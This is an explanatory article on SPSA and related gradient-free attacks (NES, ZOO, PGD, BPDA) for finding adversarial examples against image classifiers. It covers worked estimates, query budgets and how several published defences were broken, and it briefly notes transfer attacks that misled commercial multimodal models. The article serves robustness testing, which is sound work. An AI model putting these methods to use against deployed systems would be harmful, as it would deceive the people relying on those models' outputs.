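# SPSA as a gradient-free attack for stress-testing black-box AI models

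## Testing AI models with inputs built to make them fail

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is a method for optimising functions that can be measured but not differentiated. It estimates a function's slope from two measurements, however many variables the function has. The method dates from 1992. It became a tool for testing AI models in 2018, when Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues used it in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* to search for images that make classifiers fail. Researchers call any such search an attack, even when the model's own developer runs it.

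Ordinary testing draws inputs at random and counts the errors. This works badly for rare failures, which an attack searches for deliberately. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) shows that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### An adversarial example and its budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within set limits, so that a model fails on it. The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers shifted the pixels by amounts too small to see, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. (The percentages appear with the picture in *Convolutional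 neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.)

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect by simple addition. Suppose a model multiplies each number in the image by a weight and sums the results. If each of n numbers changes by ε in the direction that increases the sum, and the weights have average size m, the sum rises by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. With ε and m both at 0.01, the sum rises by about 15. Random noise of the same size hardly moves the sum because the changes mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.01, the typical shift is about 0.04. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. Others have proposed that the cause is instead models' reliance on image patterns that do not match human perception. On either account, the direction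 of the change matters far more than its size, and an attack searches for that direction.

The limit on the change is called the perturbation budget, written ε. A digital image normally stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of "8 out of 255 per pixel", or 8/255, lets the tester change every value in the image at once, each by at most 8. A value of 100 could then end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Many papers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, which makes the same budget 0.031. In symbols, the rule is ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, where x₀ is the original image, x is the changed one, and the left side is the largest change to any single value. In the panda example, ε corresponded to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

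Testers choose ε by convention. Uesato and colleagues used 8 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 2 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The limit has to be small enough that the correct answer stays the same; otherwise the model's new answer might be right. A real attacker could also rotate the picture or put a sticker on the object, and Carlini and colleagues concede that per-pixel limits match real threats poorly. They defend the convention on the grounds that a model that fails within such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic conditions too. Passing the test does not show that a model would withstand those conditions.

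### The loss, and how PGD lowers it

A search needs a number that shows whether it is getting closer. That number is the loss. Developers train a model by pushing a loss down, and an attack can simply push the same training loss up. Uesato and colleagues instead pushed down a margin loss, which they took from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It is the score of the true class minus the best score among all the other classes:

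J(x) = score of the true class − highest other score

Take a made-up classifier with three classes and a photograph of a panda:

| Image | Panda | Gibbon | Bear | Margin loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5 | panda |
| Partly changed | 5.4 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 5.4 − 5.1 = 0.3 | panda |
| Changed further | 5.0 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 5.0 − 5.6 = −0.6 | gibbon |

The loss is positive while the model is right and negative when it is wrong, so the attack succeeds as soon as the loss drops below zero. In the middle row, the label has not changed, but the loss has fallen most of the way to zero, so a search that uses the loss will continue in that direction.

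The scores here are logits, a network's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities. Uesato and colleagues preferred logits because they vary closer to linearly with changes in the image, which makes the search easier. A tester who receives only probabilities can still calculate the margin, because the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

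If the tester holds the model's weights, there is an efficient way to lower the loss. Calculus then yields the gradient, a list with one entry per colour value that gives how fast the loss changes as that value changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient once, moving every value by the full ε in the helpful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark. For the margin loss, each step has the form

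x(next) = Π[ x − α · sign(∇J(x)) ]

where ∇J(x) is the gradient, α is the step size, and Π stands for moving any value that has left the budget back to its edge.

Suppose a single colour value in an image begins at 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. This budget and step are typical; *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses them with 100 steps. PGD starts from a random point inside the budget, say 97. The gradient entry for this value is positive, so lowering the value lowers the loss, and PGD moves it to 95 and then to 93. The next step would take it to 91, which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 92. It stays there until the gradient entry changes sign, then moves back up to 94. PGD updates every other value in the image by the same rule at the same time, and after the last step the tester checks whether the margin has fallen below zero.

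The random start helps keep PGD from getting stuck. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses for a given image clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack that relies only on gradients would do much better. They acknowledge that the experiment does not rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss that none of the runs came near. The conjecture also assumes that the gradients are useful for finding inputs with high loss.

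### What the tester can see

PGD needs the model's weights, which most commercial developers don't release. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but can query it, where a query is one input and the output it returns. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attacks depend heavily on what the output contains.

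| Access | What the tester learns about the margin loss | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients (white-box) | Its value and its exact gradient | PGD |
| Scores (black-box) | Its value, one query at a time | Score-based attacks, including SPSA |
| Labels only (black-box) | Whether it is above or below zero | Decision-based attacks |

A tester who can see the model's scores can measure the loss at any chosen image but has no formula to differentiate. Score-based attacks instead query the model at nearby images and compare the results, and SPSA is one way of choosing those images. If the tester sees only labels, the first two rows of the panda table look identical. Decision-based attacks therefore start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong, which takes many more queries.

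Transfer attacks avoid the problem by running a white-box attack such as PGD on a surrogate, a substitute model whose weights are available, and sending the finished image to the target. This works because different models often fail on the same inputs. The tester needs almost nothing from the target, not even scores, unless they choose to train the surrogate on the target's answers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary PGD on public image models to make images that misled commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate transfer method. With a budget of 16/255, it succeeded 66.7% of the time on average in August 2026 against five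 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A transfer attack cannot correct itself, so if the surrogate differs from the target in a way that matters, the image fails and the tester learns little about why.

A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box one, as Carlini and colleagues note, but the converse is false. They still advise trying gradient-free attacks such as SPSA on models with open weights, because a model's gradients can be missing or misleading (gradient masking) even when adversarial examples exist close by.

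### What a search can prove

The quantity a tester would like to know is the adversarial risk. For each test input, take the worst loss that any change within the budget could produce, then average over the inputs:

L = average over (x₀, y) of [ largest loss at any x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here y is the correct label, and the loss grows as the model does worse. It can be the training loss, for example, or a count of 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The average loss is easy to estimate from a sample of inputs. The largest loss is hard to find because even a small image allows too many combinations of changes to try them all, so testers run an attack and use whatever loss it reaches.

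Most papers report the result as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under a given attack. It can be far below ordinary accuracy, even for models trained to resist attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 such models on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of four attacks, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The models averaged 87.49% accuracy on unchanged images and 53.44% under attack. The most robust model scored 93.6% on unchanged images and 75.28% under attack.

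The 75.28% figure depends on both the model and the attacks used. An attack finds only real failures, but it can miss some. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and the measured risk is a lower bound on the true risk.

Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and combining them can tighten it. Suppose a model classifies 940 of 1,000 unchanged images correctly. PGD finds adversarial examples for 190 of the 940, which leaves a robust accuracy of 75%. SPSA finds them for 260, which leaves 68%. If 150 images are on both lists, the two attacks together have broken 300, so the true robust accuracy is at most 64%. A third attack might lower this bound, but even a weak one can't raise it, so it makes sense to pool results image by image instead of reporting only the best single attack.

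Anyone can verify a failure by measuring the change against the budget, sending the image to the model and reading the answer. For a classifier with fixed behaviour, this check is conclusive. Chat models need more care because their answers vary between runs and somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. In one set of tests, Zhang and colleagues repeated each query five times and reported the average. Jia and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, compare the target's description of the attacked image with its description of the picture it was meant to pass for. They counted a success when the similarity score reached 0.5, so their success rate depends on that threshold.

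When an attack fails, the model may be robust around the tested input, or the attack may have been too weak, with too few steps, a badly chosen step size or uninformative gradients. Mądry and colleagues wrote that one can "never be certain" an attack has found the worst example. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a partial check, which is to build a version of the model with a known weakness and run the same attack on it. If the attack misses the planted weakness, its failure on the original model is not evidence that the original is robust. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient to show that the attack is strong enough.

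A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on a model's robustness, which attacks cannot, by showing that no change within the budget alters the answer for a particular input. Carlini and colleagues prefer proof where it is available, but they report that verifying even modestly sized networks is often computationally intractable. Such proofs also require the model's weights, so a tester without them has to rely on attacks, which can find failures but can't rule them out. The remaining questions about SPSA are whether it finds failures that weaker attacks miss and whether a tester can trust it on a black-box model.

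## How SPSA estimates a gradient from two measurements

James Spall of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed SPSA for systems that engineers can run but can't describe with an equation. He published an early version in 1987 and the main theory in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (1992). The goal is to find the values of D variables that minimize a function f. The engineer, like a tester who sees only a model's scores, can measure f at chosen values but has no formula for its gradient, and each measurement may contain random noise.

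Spall's *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (1998) gives traffic lights as one example. The variables are the timings of all the signals in a road network, and f measures how badly the traffic flows. Weather, accidents and drivers' behaviour add noise. A realistic equation for the whole network would be extremely complicated, but the engineer can try a set of timings and record what happens.

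### One variable at a time, or all at once

The classical way to estimate a gradient is to change one variable at a time. The engineer raises variable i by a small amount c and measures f, then lowers it by c from its original value and measures f again. The estimate for entry i of the gradient is

[ f(x + c·eᵢ) − f(x − c·eᵢ) ] / 2c

where eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Doing this for every variable takes 2D measurements. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a single gradient costs 6,144 queries. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it costs 301,056. An attack that works like PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

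SPSA changes all the variables at once. The tester draws a random vector Δ whose entries are each +1 or −1 with equal probability (a Rademacher vector), then measures f at x + cΔ and at x − cΔ. The estimate for entry i is

ĝᵢ = [ f(x + cΔ) − f(x − cΔ) ] / (2c·Δᵢ)

The numerator is the same for every entry of the estimate, so two measurements are enough for any number of variables. Since Δᵢ is either +1 or −1, the entries differ only in sign. A real gradient rarely has this form, so a single estimate is usually wrong.

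### A worked example

Take a function of three variables:

f = x₁² + 3·x₂ − x₁·x₃

At the point (1, 0, 2), the function's value is −1 and its true gradient is (0, 3, −1). Changing one variable at a time with c = 0.1 takes six measurements and recovers this gradient exactly.

Now suppose that SPSA draws the signs (+, −, +), again with c = 0.1. The two measurements are

f(1.1, −0.1, 2.1) = 1.21 − 0.30 − 2.31 = −1.40

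f(0.9, 0.1, 1.9) = 0.81 + 0.30 − 1.71 = −0.60

The difference is −0.80, and dividing it by 0.2 gives −4. Dividing −4 by each sign gives the estimate (−4, 4, −4), which is a poor match for the true gradient (0, 3, −1). The first variable has zero slope at this point, yet its entry in the estimate has the same magnitude as the others.

There are eight possible sign vectors, but reversing all the signs only swaps the two measurements and leaves the estimate unchanged. That leaves four distinct cases, all equally likely:

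| Signs | f at x + 0.1Δ | f at x − 0.1Δ | Difference ÷ 0.2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | −0.80 | −1.20 | 2 | (2, 2, 2) |
| +, +, − | −0.58 | −1.38 | 4 | (4, 4, −4) |
| +, −, + | −1.40 | −0.60 | −4 | (−4, 4, −4) |
| +, −, − | −1.18 | −0.78 | −2 | (−2, 2, 2) |
| Average | | | | (0, 3, −1) |

None of the four estimates is close to the gradient, but their average equals it exactly.

Even a bad estimate can be useful. If the search steps against (−4, 4, −4), scaled by 0.01, it arrives at (1.04, −0.04, 2.04), and f falls from −1 to −1.16. A step of the same length directly against the true gradient would have lowered f further, to about −1.22. With random signs and no noise, a small enough step against an SPSA estimate never goes uphill, because the estimate never points more than 90 degrees away from the true gradient. The step may make little progress, though, if f is nearly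 flat along the chosen direction.

### Why the errors cancel

For a small c, the function is close to a straight line in any direction, so its change is roughly the sum of each variable's slope times that variable's change. Writing gⱼ for the true gradient entries,

f(x + cΔ) − f(x − cΔ) ≈ 2c·(g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + … + g_DΔ_D)

Dividing by 2c·Δᵢ gives

ĝᵢ ≈ gᵢ + the sum, over every other variable j, of gⱼ·(Δⱼ/Δᵢ)

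The estimate is therefore the correct entry plus interference from the other variables. In the example, the first entry with signs (+, −, +) is 0 + 3·(−1) + (−1)·(+1) = −4, which is entirely interference because the correct entry is 0. Each ratio Δⱼ/Δᵢ is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, independently of the gradient, so the interference averages to zero and the correct entry remains. Measurement noise also averages out, as long as it is no more likely to push the difference up than down.

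The straight-line approximation leaves out the function's curvature. Curvature of the kind that a squared term produces adds the same amount to f(x + cΔ) and f(x − cΔ), so it cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. This is why the average in the example was exact, even though f contains x₁². The first terms that remain involve third derivatives and are proportional to c² after the division by 2c. Spall calls the estimate "almost unbiased" for this reason.

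For example, the function x³ has a slope of 3 at x = 1. Measuring at 1.1 and 0.9 gives an estimate of (1.331 − 0.729)/0.2 = 3.01, and measuring at 1.2 and 0.8 gives 3.04. Doubling c from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore quadruples the error. Making c very small doesn't solve this when the measurements are noisy, because dividing by 2c magnifies the noise.

A larger c can also help. For example, the loss x + 0.01·sin(1000x) rises steadily overall but has tiny ripples. Its exact slope swings between −9 and 11 over very short distances, so a method that follows the gradient will often go the wrong way. The two-sided difference with c = 0.1 always lies between 0.9 and 1.1, close to the overall slope of 1. Uesato and colleagues make the same point about attacks, noting that an analytic gradient describes an infinitesimally small region around the image, whereas SPSA measures the change in loss over a finite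 distance, which may be more informative if the loss oscillates rapidly.

### What the two measurements save

Spall argues that SPSA usually reaches the same accuracy in the same number of steps as the one-at-a-time method, provided that the function is smooth enough and the step sizes shrink at suitable rates. Each step goes somewhat astray, but the next one starts from the new point with fresh random signs, and the errors largely cancel over many steps. In theory, SPSA therefore needs only 1/D of the measurements.

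Spall gives the example of a simulated wastewater plant controlled by a neural network with 412 weights. The one-at-a-time method needed 824 measurements per step, and SPSA needed two. After the first few steps, the two methods performed about equally well at each step. Over 80 steps, SPSA used 160 measurements and the other method used 65,920. In a field test that searched for buried objects by passing electric current through the ground, SPSA took about four minutes on a 1990s PC. Spall estimates that the one-at-a-time method would have taken six to seven hours.

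These cases suit SPSA because the measurements are noisy or uncertain and the wastewater example has at most hundreds of variables. They support the claim that a search can succeed with poor gradient estimates, but they don't show how many steps it would need on an image with 150,528 values.

### The attack, line by line

Uesato and colleagues turned SPSA into an attack by letting f be the margin loss and x the image. They write δ for the distance that Spall calls c. For each image, the attack runs as follows:

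1. Start from a random point within the budget, and move any colour value that falls outside the valid range back into it.
2. Draw n Rademacher vectors v₁, …, vₙ, each with one random sign per colour value.
3. For each vector, query the model at x + δvᵢ and x − δvᵢ, compute the margin loss of both images, and form the SPSA estimate gᵢ.
4. Average the n estimates.
5. Change the image with one step of Adam, a standard optimiser, using the average as the gradient.
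6. Project the result back into the budget, as PGD does.
7. Stop if the margin loss is below −5 or after 100 steps. Otherwise, draw new vectors and repeat from step 2.

The averaging in step 4 is the main difference from Spall's basic version, which uses one pair of measurements per step. Spall had already suggested averaging to reduce noise, though it requires more measurements. In the worked example, averaging (4, 4, −4) and (−4, 4, −4) gives (0, 4, −4), which is closer to (0, 3, −1) than either estimate alone. Uesato and colleagues found that averaging sped up convergence, and it also suits graphics processors, which can evaluate many images in parallel.

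Adam keeps two running averages for each colour value, one of the gradient entry and one of its square. In its usual form, the update is

m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g

s ← 0.999·s + 0.001·g²

x ← x − α·m/√s

with a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero. Here g is the estimated gradient entry and α is the learning rate. The average m carries information over from earlier steps, so random errors partly cancel between steps as well as within them. Dividing by √s removes the overall scale of the gradient, and each value moves by roughly α or less.

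Adam once made a programming error in SPSA harmless. Uesato and colleagues released their attack in CleverHans, an open-source library that Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) describe in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. The library gives researchers standard versions of attacks, so that a model doesn't get a high robust accuracy just because the attack was badly written. A user later reported in *TensorFlow Implementation of SPSA seems to calculate gradient incorrectly* that the code multiplied the gradient by an extra factor of δ, making it 100 times too small. While working on a fix, the user realised that Adam would cancel the factor anyway. With an ordinary gradient step, the error would have made the attack 100 times slower.

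Step 6 projects the image that the attack keeps, but not the images it uses for measurement. Those differ from the kept image by δ in every colour value, so they can fall slightly outside the budget. This doesn't invalidate a failure, because the final image must still be within the budget.

The threshold of −5 in step 7 makes the attack continue after the first misclassification, until a wrong class scores 5 higher than the true class. This produces a more confident error, but with a small risk that the search will cross the boundary and then return to a correctly classified image. According to the documentation of CleverHans' *attacks module*, a threshold of zero guarantees that the attack returns any failure it finds. Zero is therefore better for a tester who only wants to know whether a failure exists.

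### Settings and the number of queries

| Setting | Value in Uesato and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|
| Measurement distance δ | 0.01 |
| Adam learning rate α | 0.01 |
| Batch size | 8,192 |
| Maximum number of steps | 100 |
| Stopping threshold for the margin loss | −5 |

The values of δ and α make sense if colours run from 0 to 1, where 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 levels. On a scale of 0 to 255, a hundred steps of 0.01 would move a colour by only about one level, too little to reach a budget of 8. The attack keeps the measurement distance δ and the step size α fixed, whereas Spall's version shrinks both as the search proceeds.

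The batch size of 8,192 could count either vectors or queries. Uesato and colleagues' algorithm draws n vectors and queries the model twice for each. If the batch size is the number of vectors, each step takes 16,384 queries, and 100 steps take 1,638,400. The paper's appendix suggests this reading by describing the batch size as the number of finite-difference estimates. The CleverHans source code, however, defines it as "the number of evaluated inputs for each update", which means 4,096 pairs per step and 819,200 queries over 100 steps. Because the researchers released this code as their own implementation, the maximum per image is more likely about 0.8 million queries. Checking the stopping rule adds one query per step.

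Most images need far fewer queries. Uesato and colleagues report that the attack often finished in under ten steps, which is fewer than 82,000 queries by the lower count. PGD would need one gradient calculation per step.

With these settings, SPSA doesn't always use fewer queries than the one-at-a-time method. For a CIFAR-10 image, it uses 8,192 queries per step, while measuring every gradient entry separately would take 6,144. For a 224 by 224 photograph, separate measurements would take about 37 times as many queries as SPSA. Uesato and colleagues chose a large batch because they wanted a reliable attack, and they say that testers who need to use fewer queries can reduce it.

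Anyone comparing published results has to check what the software counts as a sample. In torchattacks, another open-source library, each sample is a pair of measurements, so the default of 128 samples uses 256 queries per step. CleverHans also defaults to 128 samples, but uses only 128 queries. A more serious problem is that torchattacks, by default, starts from the unchanged image and takes a single step with a learning rate of 0.01. Adam's first step moves each value by at most the learning rate, so the attack can't change any colour value by more than 0.01, even if the tester allows changes of up to 0.3.

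### NES and ZOO

Natural evolution strategies (NES) is the closest relative of SPSA among the score-based attacks. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, adapted it from earlier work on optimisation. NES replaces the loss at a single image with the average loss over a cloud of random images around it, and estimates the gradient of that average. The cloud has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, so most of the random changes to a colour value are small and a few are large. Like SPSA, the attack measures the loss in opposite pairs:

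ĝ = average over u of [ f(x + σu) − f(x − σu) ]·u / 2σ

Here u is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets how widely the sampled points spread. NES multiplies the difference by the direction u, whereas SPSA divides by it.

Multiplying works for much the same reason as dividing. To first order, entry i of the estimate is gᵢ·uᵢ² plus interference from the other variables. The interference averages to zero and uᵢ² averages to 1, so the entry averages to gᵢ. Ilyas and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, which is exactly true for the gradient of the average loss over the cloud. As an estimate of the gradient at the image itself, it has a bias proportional to σ², just as SPSA's estimate has a bias proportional to c².

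If every entry of u is +1 or −1, multiplying by an entry gives the same result as dividing by it, because 1 divided by −1 is −1. With Gaussian directions, the results can be very different. Suppose u = (0.5, −1.2, 0.01) in the worked example. The difference between the two measurements, divided by 2σ, is −3.61. Multiplying this by the third entry of u gives −0.04, while dividing by it gives −361. The true value is −1. Dividing by Gaussian numbers can produce enormous errors because they are often close to zero. This is why Uesato and colleagues used random signs for SPSA, even though earlier researchers had often used Gaussian directions when applying such methods to neural networks.

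The attacks also differ in ways mostly unrelated to the estimator. Ilyas and colleagues used a population of 50 for each gradient estimate, with σ = 0.001, and moved the image according to the sign of the estimate, as in PGD. Uesato and colleagues used thousands of queries and the Adam optimizer. A tester who compares the two published attacks without matching their batch sizes and step rules is therefore largely comparing those settings.

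ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), an attack that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes one variable at a time. It avoids estimating the full gradient by measuring only some of the colour values before each update and changing only those. Uesato and colleagues tested a version that applies Adam separately to each value, without the shortcuts that Chen and colleagues added for large images.

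| Method | Direction u | Estimate from d = f(x + cu) − f(x − cu) |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA | Every entry is +1 or −1 | Entry i is d/(2c·uᵢ) |
| NES | Every entry is a Gaussian random number | Entry i is d·uᵢ/(2c), with σ in the role of c |
| ZOO | One entry is 1 and the rest are 0 | The chosen entry is d/(2c), with no estimate for the others |

In the worked example, one pair of ZOO measurements gives the exact slope along x₂, which is 3, but no information about x₁ or x₃. One SPSA pair gives a rough direction for all the variables together. With 8,192 queries, ZOO can measure 4,096 colour values, less than 3% of those in a 224 by 224 photograph. SPSA can use the same number of queries to make 4,096 estimates that each cover the whole image.

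Uesato and colleagues tried SPSA, NES and ZOO, and consider the choice between gradient-free methods relatively unimportant because a failure counts whichever method finds it. But a method that makes less progress per query will find fewer failures with the same number of queries.

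## Failures SPSA found that weaker attacks missed

In 2017, several research groups published defences that seemed to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples. Uesato and colleagues examined five prominent defences and broke four of them with stronger attacks. They used SPSA to break two of the four, and also ran it against the fifth to check for failures that PGD had missed. Other researchers have since used SPSA for the same purpose.

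### Obscurity and gradient masking

Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as a difference between two risks:

obscurity = true adversarial risk − adversarial risk measured with that attack

Suppose a model has adversarial examples within the budget for 90% of the test images, and an attack finds them for 30%. The model's obscurity to that attack is the difference, 60 percentage points. If a better attack finds them for 85%, the model's obscurity to the better attack is only 5 points, so obscurity depends on the attack as well as the model. In practice, nobody knows the 90% figure, but the two attacks' results show that the obscurity to the first attack is at least 85 − 30 = 55 points.

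Gradient masking is one cause of obscurity. The gradients may be absent, too small or too noisy for PGD to follow reliably. Developers can cause this on purpose or by accident. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes an accidental case. One defence ended by calculating log(exp(y)), which equals y in exact arithmetic. But once y passes about 88, exp(y) is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, and the gradient becomes unstable. Removing the calculation was enough to break the defence.

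Obscurity can also arise without any masking, as when a transfer attack fails on a target whose own gradients are perfectly usable.

### When a good score counts as evidence

Uesato and colleagues start from the point that an attack can understate the true risk but never overstate it. Their argument then has four steps:

1. A low measured risk has two possible explanations. The model may have few adversarial examples, or it may have many that the attack fails to find.
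2. A defence can produce the second situation by interfering with the attack, without removing any adversarial examples.
3. The score can be the same in both situations, so the score alone can't show which one holds.
4. A good score is therefore evidence of robustness only if the attack would probably have found adversarial examples had they existed.

The last step matters because a researcher can often judge it before running any experiment. Uesato and colleagues suggest checking whether a perfect result on the attack's own objective would also fool the real target, and whether the loss is smooth enough for a gradient search. Transfer attacks often fail the first check because, even with unlimited computing power, they find the best image for the surrogate, which may not fool the target. Vanishing gradients and discrete operations interfere with gradient search, so they make neural networks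 hard to attack for the same reason they make them hard to train.

On these grounds, Uesato and colleagues suspected four of the five defences in advance, and their experiments confirmed the suspicion each time. They chose the defences to illustrate the argument, so the experiments don't show how common obscurity was across the field. But they tried to choose strong examples, including the two highest-scoring entries in a 2017 competition for defences.

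Uesato and colleagues partly accept the argument that hidden adversarial examples do little harm if real attackers can't find them either. They credit some of the same defences with real progress against attackers who have no access to the model and don't know which defence it uses. But they give three reasons to want models whose failures an efficient attack can find. Without such an attack, researchers can't tell a strong defence from a weak test. Developers of high-stakes systems need to know about rare catastrophic failures before deployment. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist adversarial examples by training on them, only works if developers can find those examples efficiently.

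### Five defences and the attacks used on them

Before running their own attack, Uesato and colleagues repeated each defence's original kind of evaluation under common conditions, so their starting figures differ slightly from the published ones.

| Defence | Images and budget | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | New attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
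| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 75% | PGD on the whole system | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 36% | Gradients averaged over the randomness | About 1% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

Guo and colleagues proposed the JPEG defence, which transforms an image before classifying it to remove adversarial changes. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and a rounded number usually stays the same when its input changes slightly. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't attack the full system directly. Guo and colleagues instead used transfer attacks, in which they built adversarial images against the network without compression and then tested them on the defended version. When Uesato and colleagues did this with PGD, the defended network kept 15% accuracy, compared with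 0% for the undefended one.

SPSA needs only the outputs of the full system, including the JPEG compression. Its measurement distance of about 2.5 colour levels is large enough to push some of the rounded numbers up or down a step, so the two measurements differ even where the exact gradient is zero. SPSA reduced accuracy to 0%. Uesato and colleagues describe JPEG as one of the weaker transformations that Guo and colleagues proposed, and say they chose it because it shows the problem so clearly. They expected the same argument to apply to the other transformations.

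Song and colleagues built PixelDefend around PixelCNN, a model that estimates how probable an image is given its training images. PixelDefend shifts each input towards a more probable image and passes the result to the classifier. The shifting takes many steps, and the gradient shrinks towards zero when an attacker calculates it back through all of them, so Song and colleagues considered an attack on the full system impractical. The strongest attack in their evaluation altered each image with a single gradient step against the undefended network, then gave the altered image to the defended system. PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy under that attack, but only 10% when SPSA attacked the full system.

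Two features of this experiment make the exact figure uncertain. Uesato and colleagues tested only 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the other defences, because each SPSA query runs the whole purification procedure, which requires heavy computation. With 100 images, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 6% to 17%. They also attacked their own version of PixelDefend, which adjusts the whole image by gradient descent, while the original adjusts one pixel at a time. Neither feature comes close to explaining a fall of 65 points. Uesato and colleagues add that the computation needed for each query is itself a form of obscurity, since a longer search might find further failures.

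Uesato and colleagues broke the guided denoiser with PGD, not SPSA. Liao and colleagues had trained this neural network to remove adversarial changes from an image before classification, and their system won the 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know the defence. The attack in their own "white-box" evaluation failed because it was generated against the classifier without the denoiser and then transferred to the full system. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network with usable gradients, so Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, which reduced accuracy from 75% to 0%.

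The runner-up in the competition, by Xie and colleagues, resizes each image by a random amount and adds random padding before classifying it. The designers' strongest attack averaged the predictions of 21 fixed combinations of size and padding, and reduced accuracy to 36% in the replication. Such an attack can find an image that is misclassified under those 21 combinations but few others. Uesato and colleagues drew a new random combination at every step and followed the gradient for that combination, so the search had to find an image that worked on average across all combinations. This reduced accuracy to about 1%.

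Gradient-based attacks broke two of the four defences that failed, once they included the whole system and its randomness. The evidence for SPSA comes from the other two, JPEG compression and PixelDefend, where the researchers had no useful gradient.

### Whether those two defences required SPSA

At almost the same time, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reached similar conclusions using different methods in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. According to Zhang and colleagues, seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, another name for gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues bypassed all seven. Tramèr and colleagues list the image transformations of Guo and colleagues among the defences that this line of work broke.

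One technique from that paper, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), addresses the problem that JPEG compression creates. The attacker runs the image through the complete system, including the rounding, but replaces the problematic step with a similar smooth function when calculating the gradient. If the step only cleans up the image, its output is close to its input, so the attacker can often calculate the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged.

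For example, suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 10, and the loss rises by 0.3 for each level the rounded value increases. The exact gradient with respect to the original value is 0 × 0.3 = 0, because a tiny change doesn't change the rounded value. BPDA treats the rounding as having a slope of 1, which gives 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. This is wrong for a tiny change but correct for a change of 10 levels, which always moves the rounded value by 10.

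A tester who holds the weights of a model with JPEG compression can therefore use BPDA, which takes much less computation than SPSA. BPDA needs one gradient calculation per step, whereas Uesato and colleagues' SPSA attack used thousands of queries. They describe gradient-free methods as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones. However, BPDA requires the tester to work out which component spoils the gradient and find a good replacement for it. SPSA requires neither and, unlike BPDA, is available to a tester who can only query the model.

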